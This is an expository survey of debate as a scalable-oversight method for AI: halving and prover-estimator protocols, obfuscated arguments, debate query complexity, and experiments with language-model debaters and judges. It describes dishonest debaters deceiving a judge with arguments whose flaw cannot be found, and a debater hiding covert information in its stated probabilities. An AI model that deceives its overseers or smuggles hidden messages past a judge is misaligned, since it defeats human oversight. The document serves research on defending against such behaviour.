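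The judge must also never make a mistake on the final step. Alice chooses where in the computation to lie, so if the judge reliably gets one kind of step wrong, she can try to lie there. A judge who is right about nearly every step could then reach the wrong verdict in nearly every debate against a liar.

Finally, the debaters need some way to show the judge the facts in dispute. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their small experiment, debaters argued about images of handwritten digits by revealing pixels, which they couldn't fake. Debate raised the accuracy of a judge that saw only six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%. The quotation tool in the Tangier debate served the same purpose less well because it couldn't check who was speaking.

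Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They treat whether lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### An honest debater with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, but still allows the dishonest debater to have it. Its protocols are *doubly efficient* because the judge does very little work and the honest debater does not do much more work than solving the problem alone would take.

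Suppose a program runs for 1,048,576 steps and outputs "no", but Alice claims it outputs "yes". She has faked step 700,000, so her version of the program's memory is wrong from then on. Bob has run the program and recorded its memory after each step. In each round, Alice states the memory's contents at the midpoint of the disputed steps, and Bob compares her statement with his record. He disputes the second half if they match and the first half if they differ.

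| Round | Alice states the memory after step | Bob's record | Stretch still in dispute | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | matches | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | differs | 524,288 to 786,432 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | matches | 655,360 to 786,432 | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | differs | 655,360 to 720,896 | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | matches | 699,999 to 700,000 | 1 |

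Twenty halvings reduce the 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps to one. The judge takes the memory that Alice gave for step 699,999, carries out the next step and sees that the result isn't what she claimed. If the step requires human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw, a person answers that one question.

Unlimited computing power wouldn't help Alice. The disputed stretch always begins with a correct state and ends with an incorrect one, so it must contain a false step. She can choose where to put it, but Bob only has to check whether each state she names matches his record. If he has no room to store a record, he can rerun the program from the start of the disputed stretch in each round. This adds at most 524,288 + 262,144 + … + 1 = 1,048,575 steps, about the same as running the program a second time. If the answer really is yes, Alice wins by reading from her own record, whichever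 halves an all-powerful Bob disputes.

The seller of rigged CDOs in the previous section was in a stronger position than Alice because he never had to say anything that an opponent with an ordinary computer could show to be false.

The protocol therefore covers problems with a step-by-step solution that the honest debater has enough computing power to carry out and whose steps the judge can check. It doesn't cover the question about the 617-digit number if only the liar has a quantum computer, because an opponent with a laptop couldn't tell whether "even" was true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) extend their result to cases where a debater first proposes a solution and then argues for it, but they count only the computation needed to defend the solution, not to find it. A debater who already has the two primes can win easily, but the protocol doesn't help anyone find them.

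The halving protocol also makes the judge read 20 complete memory states, each of which could be very long. In a second version, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on. This version allows *cross-examination*, in which the participants can question separate copies of a debater, and the copies cannot communicate with one another.

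### When people do the judging

As the previous section described, a single sender can prove any claim in PSPACE to a judge who asks random questions, so adding a second debater doesn't enlarge the class of provable claims. A second debater helps when the computation depends on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) treat this judgement as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. The theorem about single senders no longer holds in this setting, but halving still works because the judge only needs the black box's answer to the last question.

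Single senders may still be useful here. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient single-sender proofs to computations that consult a black box. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), such proofs work when either the computation tolerates errors in a small share of the black box's answers or those answers have a special algebraic structure.

People also disagree with each other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) give a version for noisy judgement. In their example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and gives a probability of ¾ that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to ¾. If he doesn't, the debaters draw a yes or no at random, with a ¾ chance of yes, and carry on. Each contributes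 a random number to the draw so that neither can rig it.

The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it can be very large. It depends on K, which measures how much errors in the individual probabilities can affect the final one. If K is 1, an error of one percentage point in every judgement changes the final probability by less than one point. Even then, the published formulas require the raters' average to be accurate to about 1/600, which takes roughly 20 million ratings. A tighter proof could probably reduce that number. The honest side is also guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, so the debaters would have to repeat the debate several times and take the majority result. For a program of 1,048,576 steps, the method saves work only if K is much smaller than 1,024, the square root of the number of steps.

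Averaging over many raters removes random mistakes but not mistakes that most people share. In slides about the same work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list shared mistakes as an open problem, since debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong.

Another limitation is that there must be a version of the argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. There may be no such version if an AI system solves problems in ways that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, by the researchers who devised the protocol, responds that human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, and that many computer scientists believe any computation can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown. The paper says this could still be far too slow. For example, a model might have learned a shortcut whose human-checkable version is about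 as long as all its training data. If the debaters try to break such a shortcut into smaller claims, the result may be an *obfuscated argument*, where both know that one of the claims is false but neither can tell which.

A debate can end in the correct verdict and still convey other information to the judge. In the version for noisy judgement, Alice's probabilities only have to be approximately right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that she can adjust them slightly to convey information about something unrelated to the question without hurting her chances of winning. The total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that Bob also look for small errors that persist over many rounds, which reduces the problem but gives the judge more work.

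### How little of the debate the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. Both debaters again have unlimited computing power.

Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take three more. For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, the total is 23 bits.

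Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply this method to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, Bob points to an error, and the judge checks only that step. The researchers prove that the number of bits the judge must read grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with some extra help that depends only on the question's length.

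The estimate that the judge reads around 20 bits for a million-bit question is a minimum. If every bit of an n-bit question can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, which is about 20 when n is a million. The upper limit depends on the size of the circuit that does the judging. With n³ gates, it would be about 63 bits, which is still a tiny part of the debate.

Random spot checks barely lower this minimum. Two questions can differ in a single bit and have opposite answers. If the liar argues as though the other question were the real one, the debate looks the same in both cases, and a judge who doesn't read that bit can't tell who is lying. But *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proved that a judge who reads a fixed number of random bits of the debate can decide debates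 on any problem in PSPACE. The two results are compatible because this limit applies only to the debate, and the judge can read the whole question.

A judge who reads 23 bits depends entirely on Bob pointing to the right gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) leave open whether reading so few bits is enough when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between language models show the same pattern.

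### Competing senders in economics

Economists have found that competition can protect a judge who reasons perfectly but hasn't seen the evidence. The prosecutor in the previous section got 60 out of 100 defendants convicted, 30 guilty and 30 innocent, by leaving the judge exactly undecided about each of them. Suppose the defence can now commission its own investigation and must also report whatever it finds. It chooses a test that clears every innocent person and 99% of the guilty. Among the 60, the test clears all 30 innocent people and an average of 29.7 guilty ones. Those it clears are slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, so the judge acquits them all. Only 0.3% of all defendants are convicted.

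The judge is still right only 70.3% of the time, but the prosecutor now has a reason to reveal everything, because doing so brings convictions back up to 30%. The defence can bring them down to 30% by doing the same, so neither side can do better than this in an *equilibrium*, where no sender gains by changing only its own plan. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that Ravindran and Cui showed in 2022 that the judge learns the whole truth in every equilibrium if the senders' interests are directly opposed and they have enough different messages to choose from. In the courtroom example, this would raise the judge's accuracy from 70% to 100%.

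Hossain and colleagues study senders whose interests may conflict only in part. For example, Uber and Lyft both know where demand is high, and each wants a driver who works for both to take its passengers. Full disclosure can still be an equilibrium, because if one company reveals the truth, the other can't change what the driver believes. This requires the driver to have a single best choice in each situation. But there can be other equilibria. Hossain and colleagues used a neural network to find outcomes that the senders prefer to full disclosure and that no sender can improve on by making a small change. Competition therefore offers weaker protection when both senders benefit from hiding something.

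A rival also makes it much harder for a sender to work out its best plan. With one sender, a standard method finds the best plan efficiently. Hossain and colleagues prove that with two senders, finding a best response to the other's plan, or even a close approximation, is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P equals NP. The receiver's belief depends on which message the rival sends, so the sender needs one plan that works across many possible beliefs. The proof concerns worst cases with many possible situations and choices, while the courtroom example is small enough to solve by hand.

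It isn't clear whether this difficulty helps the judge. A sender may fail to find the most effective deception, but senders who can't find their best responses may also never reach the equilibrium in which the judge learns the truth.

The economic results require that senders can't lie about what they found, and that the judge knows how each sender selects evidence and draws the right conclusions from it. In a refereed game, the debaters may lie and the judge only has to apply fixed rules, but the honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a false claim. Debates between language models usually meet neither set of conditions, because the debaters can lie, the judge doesn't know how they choose their arguments, and the rules rarely make them break a claim down to one checkable step.

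## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate

In the halving protocol, Bob beats Alice when she lies because he has run the disputed program and can compare every state she names with his own record. Often nobody has such a record. An honest debater facing a long obfuscated argument knows that a step is wrong but can't tell which, and neither can the opponent who made the argument.

Theorists had seen this possibility for years, but it became a practical problem when people tried debating in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems, including one about icebergs, one about a circular train track and one about a ball on a string. Judges had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

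At first, dishonest debaters were evasive, or made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. To stop this, Barnes and Christiano required debaters to state definite claims and let an opponent question a teammate of whoever had made a statement. The teammate had seen the debate only up to that statement. None of the rule changes prevented obfuscated arguments, and Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct one for every physics question they studied.

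### How to build an obfuscated argument

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has factored. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. Bob knows she is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. In a slightly simplified version, Alice picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X and none between X and its square root. One of these claims must be false, and she chooses X so that each is about equally likely to be false.

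If Bob could reliably tell which claim was false, he could factor the number. Alice can't tell either. If Bob guesses and Alice keeps splitting the range he picks, he has to guess right about 1,000 times in a row to reach a factor the judge can test.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice. Bob can give a proof that the fast test works, and he may be able to convince the judge that finding a mistake in such a proof is much easier than factoring. If Alice then fails to find a mistake in his proof, that is good evidence for it, while his failure to find one in hers is very weak evidence. However, the same trick also works in arguments that don't involve factoring.

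For instance, suppose Alice wants to show that a bridge will hold, when in fact it will collapse. She picks a related claim that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. The cables can carry the load.
2. If the cables can carry the load, the bridge will hold.

If the cables can't carry the load, claim 1 is false. If they can, claim 2 is false, because the bridge will collapse anyway. Exactly one claim is false in either case (logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first half is false), and Alice doesn't need to know which.

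She can then split each claim again. To defend any claim P, she picks another uncertain claim Q and asserts "if Q, then P" and "if (if Q, then P), then P". Both are true when P is true. When P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether Q is true. After ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 claims, of which one is false. In a real debate the claims must also sound like ones an honest debater would make, so they won't fit this pattern exactly.

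### Why the judge can't tell the two cases apart

Honest debaters need long arguments too, so a judge who protected herself by distrusting all long arguments would also distrust honest ones. A physicist may know an answer because she has seen hundreds of similar problems, but to convince a layperson she has to replace that experience with explicit steps. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out.

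A dishonest critic can respond to a long, honest argument by insisting that it contains a mistake he can't locate. An honest critic has to respond to an obfuscated argument in the same way. The judge therefore sees a long argument and a vague objection in both cases. Checking individual steps is unlikely to help her tell the cases apart, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one.

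Suppose that an argument has 1,000 steps, that a single wrong step is enough to make its conclusion false, and that the judge can check 20 steps picked at random. If exactly one step is wrong,

chance of finding it = 20/1,000 = 2%

If true and false conclusions are equally likely beforehand, checking 20 steps and finding no flaw lowers the probability that the conclusion is false only from 50% to about 49.5%. A judge who checks 20 steps and accepts the argument unless she finds a flaw is right 51% of the time. She would need to check 900 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw.

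This assumes she never misjudges a step. If she wrongly rejects one sound step in a hundred, she has about an 18% chance of rejecting a step in a perfect argument, nine times her chance of finding the real flaw in the obfuscated one. In the physics debates, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

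Now suppose that the conclusion can be false only if at least a fifth of the steps are wrong. Then

chance of finding a wrong step = 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

The same 20 checks now lower the probability of a false conclusion from 50% to about 1%. An argument is *stable* if a few wrong steps can't overturn its conclusion. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is stable or short enough for random checks to find a single flaw.

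One reader proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that a physicist may be suspicious only because the approach feels messy, and a feeling like that is hard to defend step by step.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have Alice, the *prover*, break her claim into parts. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. The researchers first published the protocol in 2025. Three others, who have since joined as authors, found an error in the main theorem, and the corrected version from July 2026 defines stability differently.

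The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small initial payment if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice declares Bob's latest probability too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into sub-claims that settle it under an agreed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
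3. Bob estimates how likely every combination of true and false sub-claims is. Together with the rule, these estimates imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains an amount proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

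Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes rise by a fixed factor in each round, so that the human verdict counts most.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims that must all be true. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim 90%. These figures are consistent, because they describe exactly one false sub-claim that could equally well be any of the ten. Alice picks a sub-claim and declares 90% too low. If a person now judges it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time:

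0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She would also average zero by saying that 90% is too high. Bob has protected himself without finding the flaw, and Alice has missed the initial payment for the right answer.

### Testing the stability condition

Bob can also use low probabilities to attack a true argument. Whether he succeeds depends on how stable the argument is, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The protocol fixes a value of ρ in advance and raises the stakes by that factor.

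An argument about a drug meets the condition for ρ = 4. Suppose that 200 of 300 studies support the claim that the drug works, and that the claim needs a majority. At least 50 of the 200, or one in four, would have to be flawed to overturn the conclusion. If Bob falsely gives the conclusion a probability of 0%, he must also imply that at least 50 of these studies are flawed, or he will contradict himself in the next round. His probabilities that the 200 studies are sound then average at most 75%. Alice picks a study to which he gave 75% or less, a person finds it sound, and she gains at least 0.25. Bob's lie saves him only the initial payment, which is 1/ρ², or about 0.06, when Alice breaks the claim down once, so he would have done better to tell the truth.

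A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right fails the condition, because its ρ is 1,000. Suppose every step is right, but Bob assigns the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99.9%, as if exactly one step were wrong. Whichever step Alice picks, she gains only 0.001. With the stakes set for ρ = 4, Bob avoids losing about 0.06 and loses only 0.001 instead, so he gains by lying.

An honest Bob would give exactly these probabilities if the proof had one hidden flaw. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments. This protects the judge from accepting a false conclusion, but she may also miss a true one. If the designers set ρ to 1,000 instead, honesty would again be the better strategy, but the initial payment would shrink to one millionth, too small to be much use in training.

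Relying on a majority of studies doesn't guarantee stability. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one flawed study is enough to overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 50.

Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Bob may object that Alice's argument is too fragile, and she loses at once if he is right. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If Alice is lying, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim at each level, so his chance of catching her over d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that minimum is about one in a thousand, so the debate has to run thousands of times. Checking every branch at those five levels instead would take about 9.5 billion human judgements if each claim had 99 parts.

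They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can work with far fewer than ρᵈ human judgements. So designers can't remove the stability condition just by finding a cleverer protocol of this kind. The single-sender proofs in *How to Avoid Debate* face the same obstacle.

People can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports a proof that a stable version exists whenever the most basic claims have enough independent evidence. The method combines the evidence by majority vote, an idea from John von Neumann. But ten articles that repeat the same faulty measurement count as only one piece of evidence, and a judge may not notice that they share a source. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, and keeping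 debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

### How much computing power the honest side needs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee for each side. If Alice is honest, can answer every sub-claim and has a stable argument, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however much computing power he has. Here d is the number of times she breaks a claim down.

The second guarantee is the one that deals with obfuscation. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold her to

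average reward ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that can be as small as the designers like. Bob needs a number of steps roughly proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², for a question of length n and q sub-claims at a time, and in each step he may consult a copy of Alice. This guarantee doesn't require her argument to be stable.

Bob's work therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the question, whereas in ordinary debate he might have to solve a problem that no computer can. But the other factors can be enormous, and 2^(3q) is about a billion with ten sub-claims at a time. The margin η also has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), or Alice could lose the honest payment and make it up elsewhere. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this multiplies Bob's work by at least 17 million. These are upper limits from a proof, and Bob might need to do much less in practice.

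The proof constructs Bob by starting with even odds on every combination of answers, then adjusting his probabilities each time Alice has a way to distinguish them from the truth, until she has none. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find, so nobody could run this procedure in practice. The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, but developers would have to hope that training produces him. The theorem also covers only Alice's average reward over many questions, so she may still get away with some false answers.

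Bob can match Alice's uncertainty only if he has access to what she knows. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, replied that the protocol is meant for two copies of one model or two similar models. A much stronger Alice should be able to find arguments that Bob can't defend against. The guarantee therefore holds even if both debaters are much stronger than the judge, but not if one debater is much stronger than the other.

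### A test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models from Meta's Llama family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, to play the two roles. The task was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The top-level claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct. Guan and Hou used stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, in place of the human judge and took a majority vote over several checks.

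In each round of training, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to lower its *Brier score*, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the truth. They adjusted the prover only every fifth round, so that the estimator had time to respond to it, as the theory recommends. They compared what happened with four assumptions behind the protocol:

| Assumption | What they tracked | What they found |
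|---|---|---|
| The estimator learns accurate probabilities | Brier score and accuracy | Large swings without steady improvement; accuracy of about 60% for the smallest model |
| Sub-claims bear on the main claim | Whether the claims stayed coherent | Sub-claims drifted off the topic |
| The prover learns to exploit the estimator's errors | Its reward, and how far training changed it | Rewards mostly negative or near zero; almost no change in the smallest model |
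| The judge is reliable | Agreement between repeated checks | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. The largest model did no better after 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because rewards that favour honesty in theory don't necessarily give a model anything it can learn from. That may be right, especially as the judge graded the estimator's probabilities for the sub-claims along the way, an advantage the protocol wouldn't normally provide. But they acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they didn't measure obfuscation. Their prover couldn't keep its sub-claims on topic, so it wasn't hiding a flaw in a clever argument. The experiment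 is good evidence that the protocol is hard to train with small models, but it barely tests whether an estimator can defeat obfuscated arguments.

### How common are such arguments?

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. One of its key assumptions is the absence of obfuscated arguments. The evidence that such arguments are a common problem comes mainly from the physics debates, and Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their examples.

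Beth Barnes gave two reasons for optimism in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving. Her recipe for building obfuscated arguments may not work for every false claim, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have done better with separate lines of evidence instead of one long chain. But she thinks it is easy to find cases where a model knows something without having a short, stable argument for it, such as when a model has learned to translate without being shown matching sentences in the two languages.

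Barnes admired the technical work on prover-estimator debate but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She wrote that it doesn't solve her original examples, because those concerned honest arguments that a judge can't distinguish from dishonest ones. A judge could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, questioned this, suggesting that most people who knew about the problem had not realised that it threatens only the judge's ability to accept true claims. They agreed that researchers should find out how often true claims have stable arguments. This matters because a protocol that rejects most true answers would be safe but of little use.

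Experiments so far don't settle the question. Irving wrote in the same discussion that the studies since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and Barnes agreed. The scarcity of reports of obfuscated arguments in debates between language models is therefore weak evidence that such arguments are rare. In a debate about a short story, for example, the honest debater has the whole text and can check any claim about it, so it is likely to find a flaw.

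## Experiments in which more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

Researchers testing debate needed questions that they knew the answers to but a judge couldn't answer alone. Short stories suited this purpose because hiding the story from the judge creates an information gap, however capable the judge is.

The earliest experiments of this kind found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to defend a right and a wrong answer to questions from QuALITY, and gave people 90 seconds to skim the story and the arguments. Quotations chosen by the writers made people more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further. The same group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension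 Questions* (2022). People chose the right answer about 72% of the time with both rounds of arguments and about 75% with quotations alone, which was not a statistically significant difference.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story completely from the judge, who could ask questions and decide when to stop. Most of their debaters and judges belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human senders, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference. This suggests that skilled senders help the judge in debate and hurt the judge in consultancy, but two kinds of sender are too few to establish a trend.

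### Building twenty debaters of different strength

Khan and colleagues tested debaters ranging from weak to strong to look for a trend. They started with four language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2.1, and strengthened them without retraining.

One method was best-of-N sampling, in which the debater wrote up to 32 versions of each argument. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo that hadn't read the story rated each version next to a stock reply in which the opponent insisted on being right. In the other method, critique and refinement, a model that knew the story wrote up to 16 criticisms of a draft, and the debater rewrote the draft to address the most helpful one. Different combinations of model and method produced 20 debaters. Best-of-N strengthened debaters more than critique did, though 32 versions worked no better than 16.

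Neither method used the correct answers, so neither pushed the debaters towards the truth. GPT-4-Turbo also judged the debates, so the debaters were choosing arguments to suit the judge.

Because model judges favoured longer arguments, Khan and colleagues kept each debater's argument between 70 and 150 words, and each consultant's between 140 and 300. They also showed each debate to model judges twice, swapping the order of the answers, because these judges tended to favour an answer for its position. At first, model judges believed invented quotations as readily as verified ones, and the quotation tool helped them only after the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions.

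The table gives judge accuracy with the strongest standard set-up, in which GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of every argument.

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story. In the human experiment, Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from 21 people on 47 questions. The unaided human score of 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so it is only a rough baseline for the 88% reached with debate. People were no more or less accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds.

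Human judges also had a fair idea of when they were right, whereas model judges were overconfident. When Khan and colleagues discarded human debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the verdicts on them were 94% accurate. Pooling up to six people's verdicts on a question raised debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Each person had read a different transcript, so pooling evened out weak performances by debaters as well as mistakes by judges.

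### How a truth advantage becomes judge accuracy

To rank the debaters, Khan and colleagues held a tournament of 40 matches. In each match, two different debaters argued over 291 questions, once on each side. The researchers then fitted *Elo ratings*, a system from chess that turns a difference in rating into an expected win rate. If debater 1 has rating E₁ and debater 2 has rating E₂,

Pr(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

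The formula gives two debaters with equal ratings a 50% chance each of winning. The ratings are set so that the unmodified Claude 2.1 is at zero. Averaged over three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 versions per argument had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 versions had −60. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of debates between them.

To see whether defending the truth helped, Khan and colleagues gave each debater two more ratings: C for when it defends the correct answer and I for when it defends the incorrect one. The difference C − I is its truth advantage. When two copies of a debater meet, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, so

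judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(C − I)/400))

A truth advantage of 100 points gives an accuracy of 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 300 points gives 85%. The model judge's 76% accuracy therefore corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points, and the human judges' 88% to about 350.

In the formula, the judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between C and I, so a debater can become much more persuasive without making the judge any more accurate. The table shows three ways a hypothetical debater might improve.

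| Debater | C | I | Truth advantage | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before improving | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| Improves equally on both sides | 150 | 50 | 100 | 64% |
| Improves more when defending the truth | 250 | 50 | 200 | 76% |
| Improves more when defending a falsehood | 150 | 150 | 0 | 50% |

The mathematics does not favour any of these outcomes. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with higher overall ratings also had larger truth advantages, as in the third row. They then ran matches between copies of each debater on 400 new questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates.

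In the third row, the debater also becomes 100 points better at defending falsehoods. The judge benefits because the opposing copy improves even more.

The most likely reason the truth advantage grew is that better debaters made better use of the story. They used more verified quotations and longer ones. In a separate test, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed the quotations and rose when they removed the arguments instead. A debater defending the truth usually has good passages to find, so skill at finding them helps that side more, while argument without quotations mostly helps the side that lacks such passages.

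One reason for caution about the trend is that persuasive skill and reading ability rose together across much of the range. The choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness more than best-of-N or critique did, and a better model also understands the story better. Best-of-N sampling gives a cleaner comparison because it leaves the model unchanged, and there too accuracy rose with persuasiveness. But Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the direction of the trend is unclear among the strongest debaters, those built on GPT-4-Turbo.

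There is less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters on people, who judged less accurately than when GPT-4-Turbo debated. The two debaters produced almost the same results, even though model judges had rated them 139 points apart, so people and models evidently differ in what persuades them.

### The opposite trend in consultancy

Khan and colleagues strengthened consultants by the same methods, and judges became less accurate. Selecting the most convincing of several arguments helped consultants defending the wrong answer more than those defending the right one. The researchers suggest that the models were already good at defending correct answers, so most of the room for improvement was in defending wrong ones.

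Part of this decline is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge in a share a of cases when it has the correct answer and a share b when it has the incorrect one. Its overall win rate is w = ½(a + b). The judge is right when it believes a correct consultant or rejects an incorrect one, so

judge accuracy = ½(a + 1 − b) = ½ + a − w ≤ 1.5 − w

If a consultant wins 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy can't exceed 60%. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the model judge agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so its low accuracy of 54% is unsurprising.

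Debate between two copies has no such ceiling, because each verdict for one copy is a verdict against the other. A judge who is generally willing to believe a debater must still choose between two claims. However persuasive the debaters become, their average win rate stays at one half, and the judge can still be right every time.

An opponent also helps when evidence is missing. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that had led a human judge to the wrong verdict. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and has an incentive to quote the missing passage. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had quoted badly. This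 was the most common cause of failure in debates, and better debaters could avoid it.

### Weaker effects on tasks without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results hold outside short stories, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three of the tasks had a text that only the senders could see, five used ordinary questions in subjects such as school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, and one combined questions with images. The senders were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

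Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Improving on a judge's unaided answers is harder, but on the tasks with a hidden text, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than alone. All of them did better still when they could read the text themselves.

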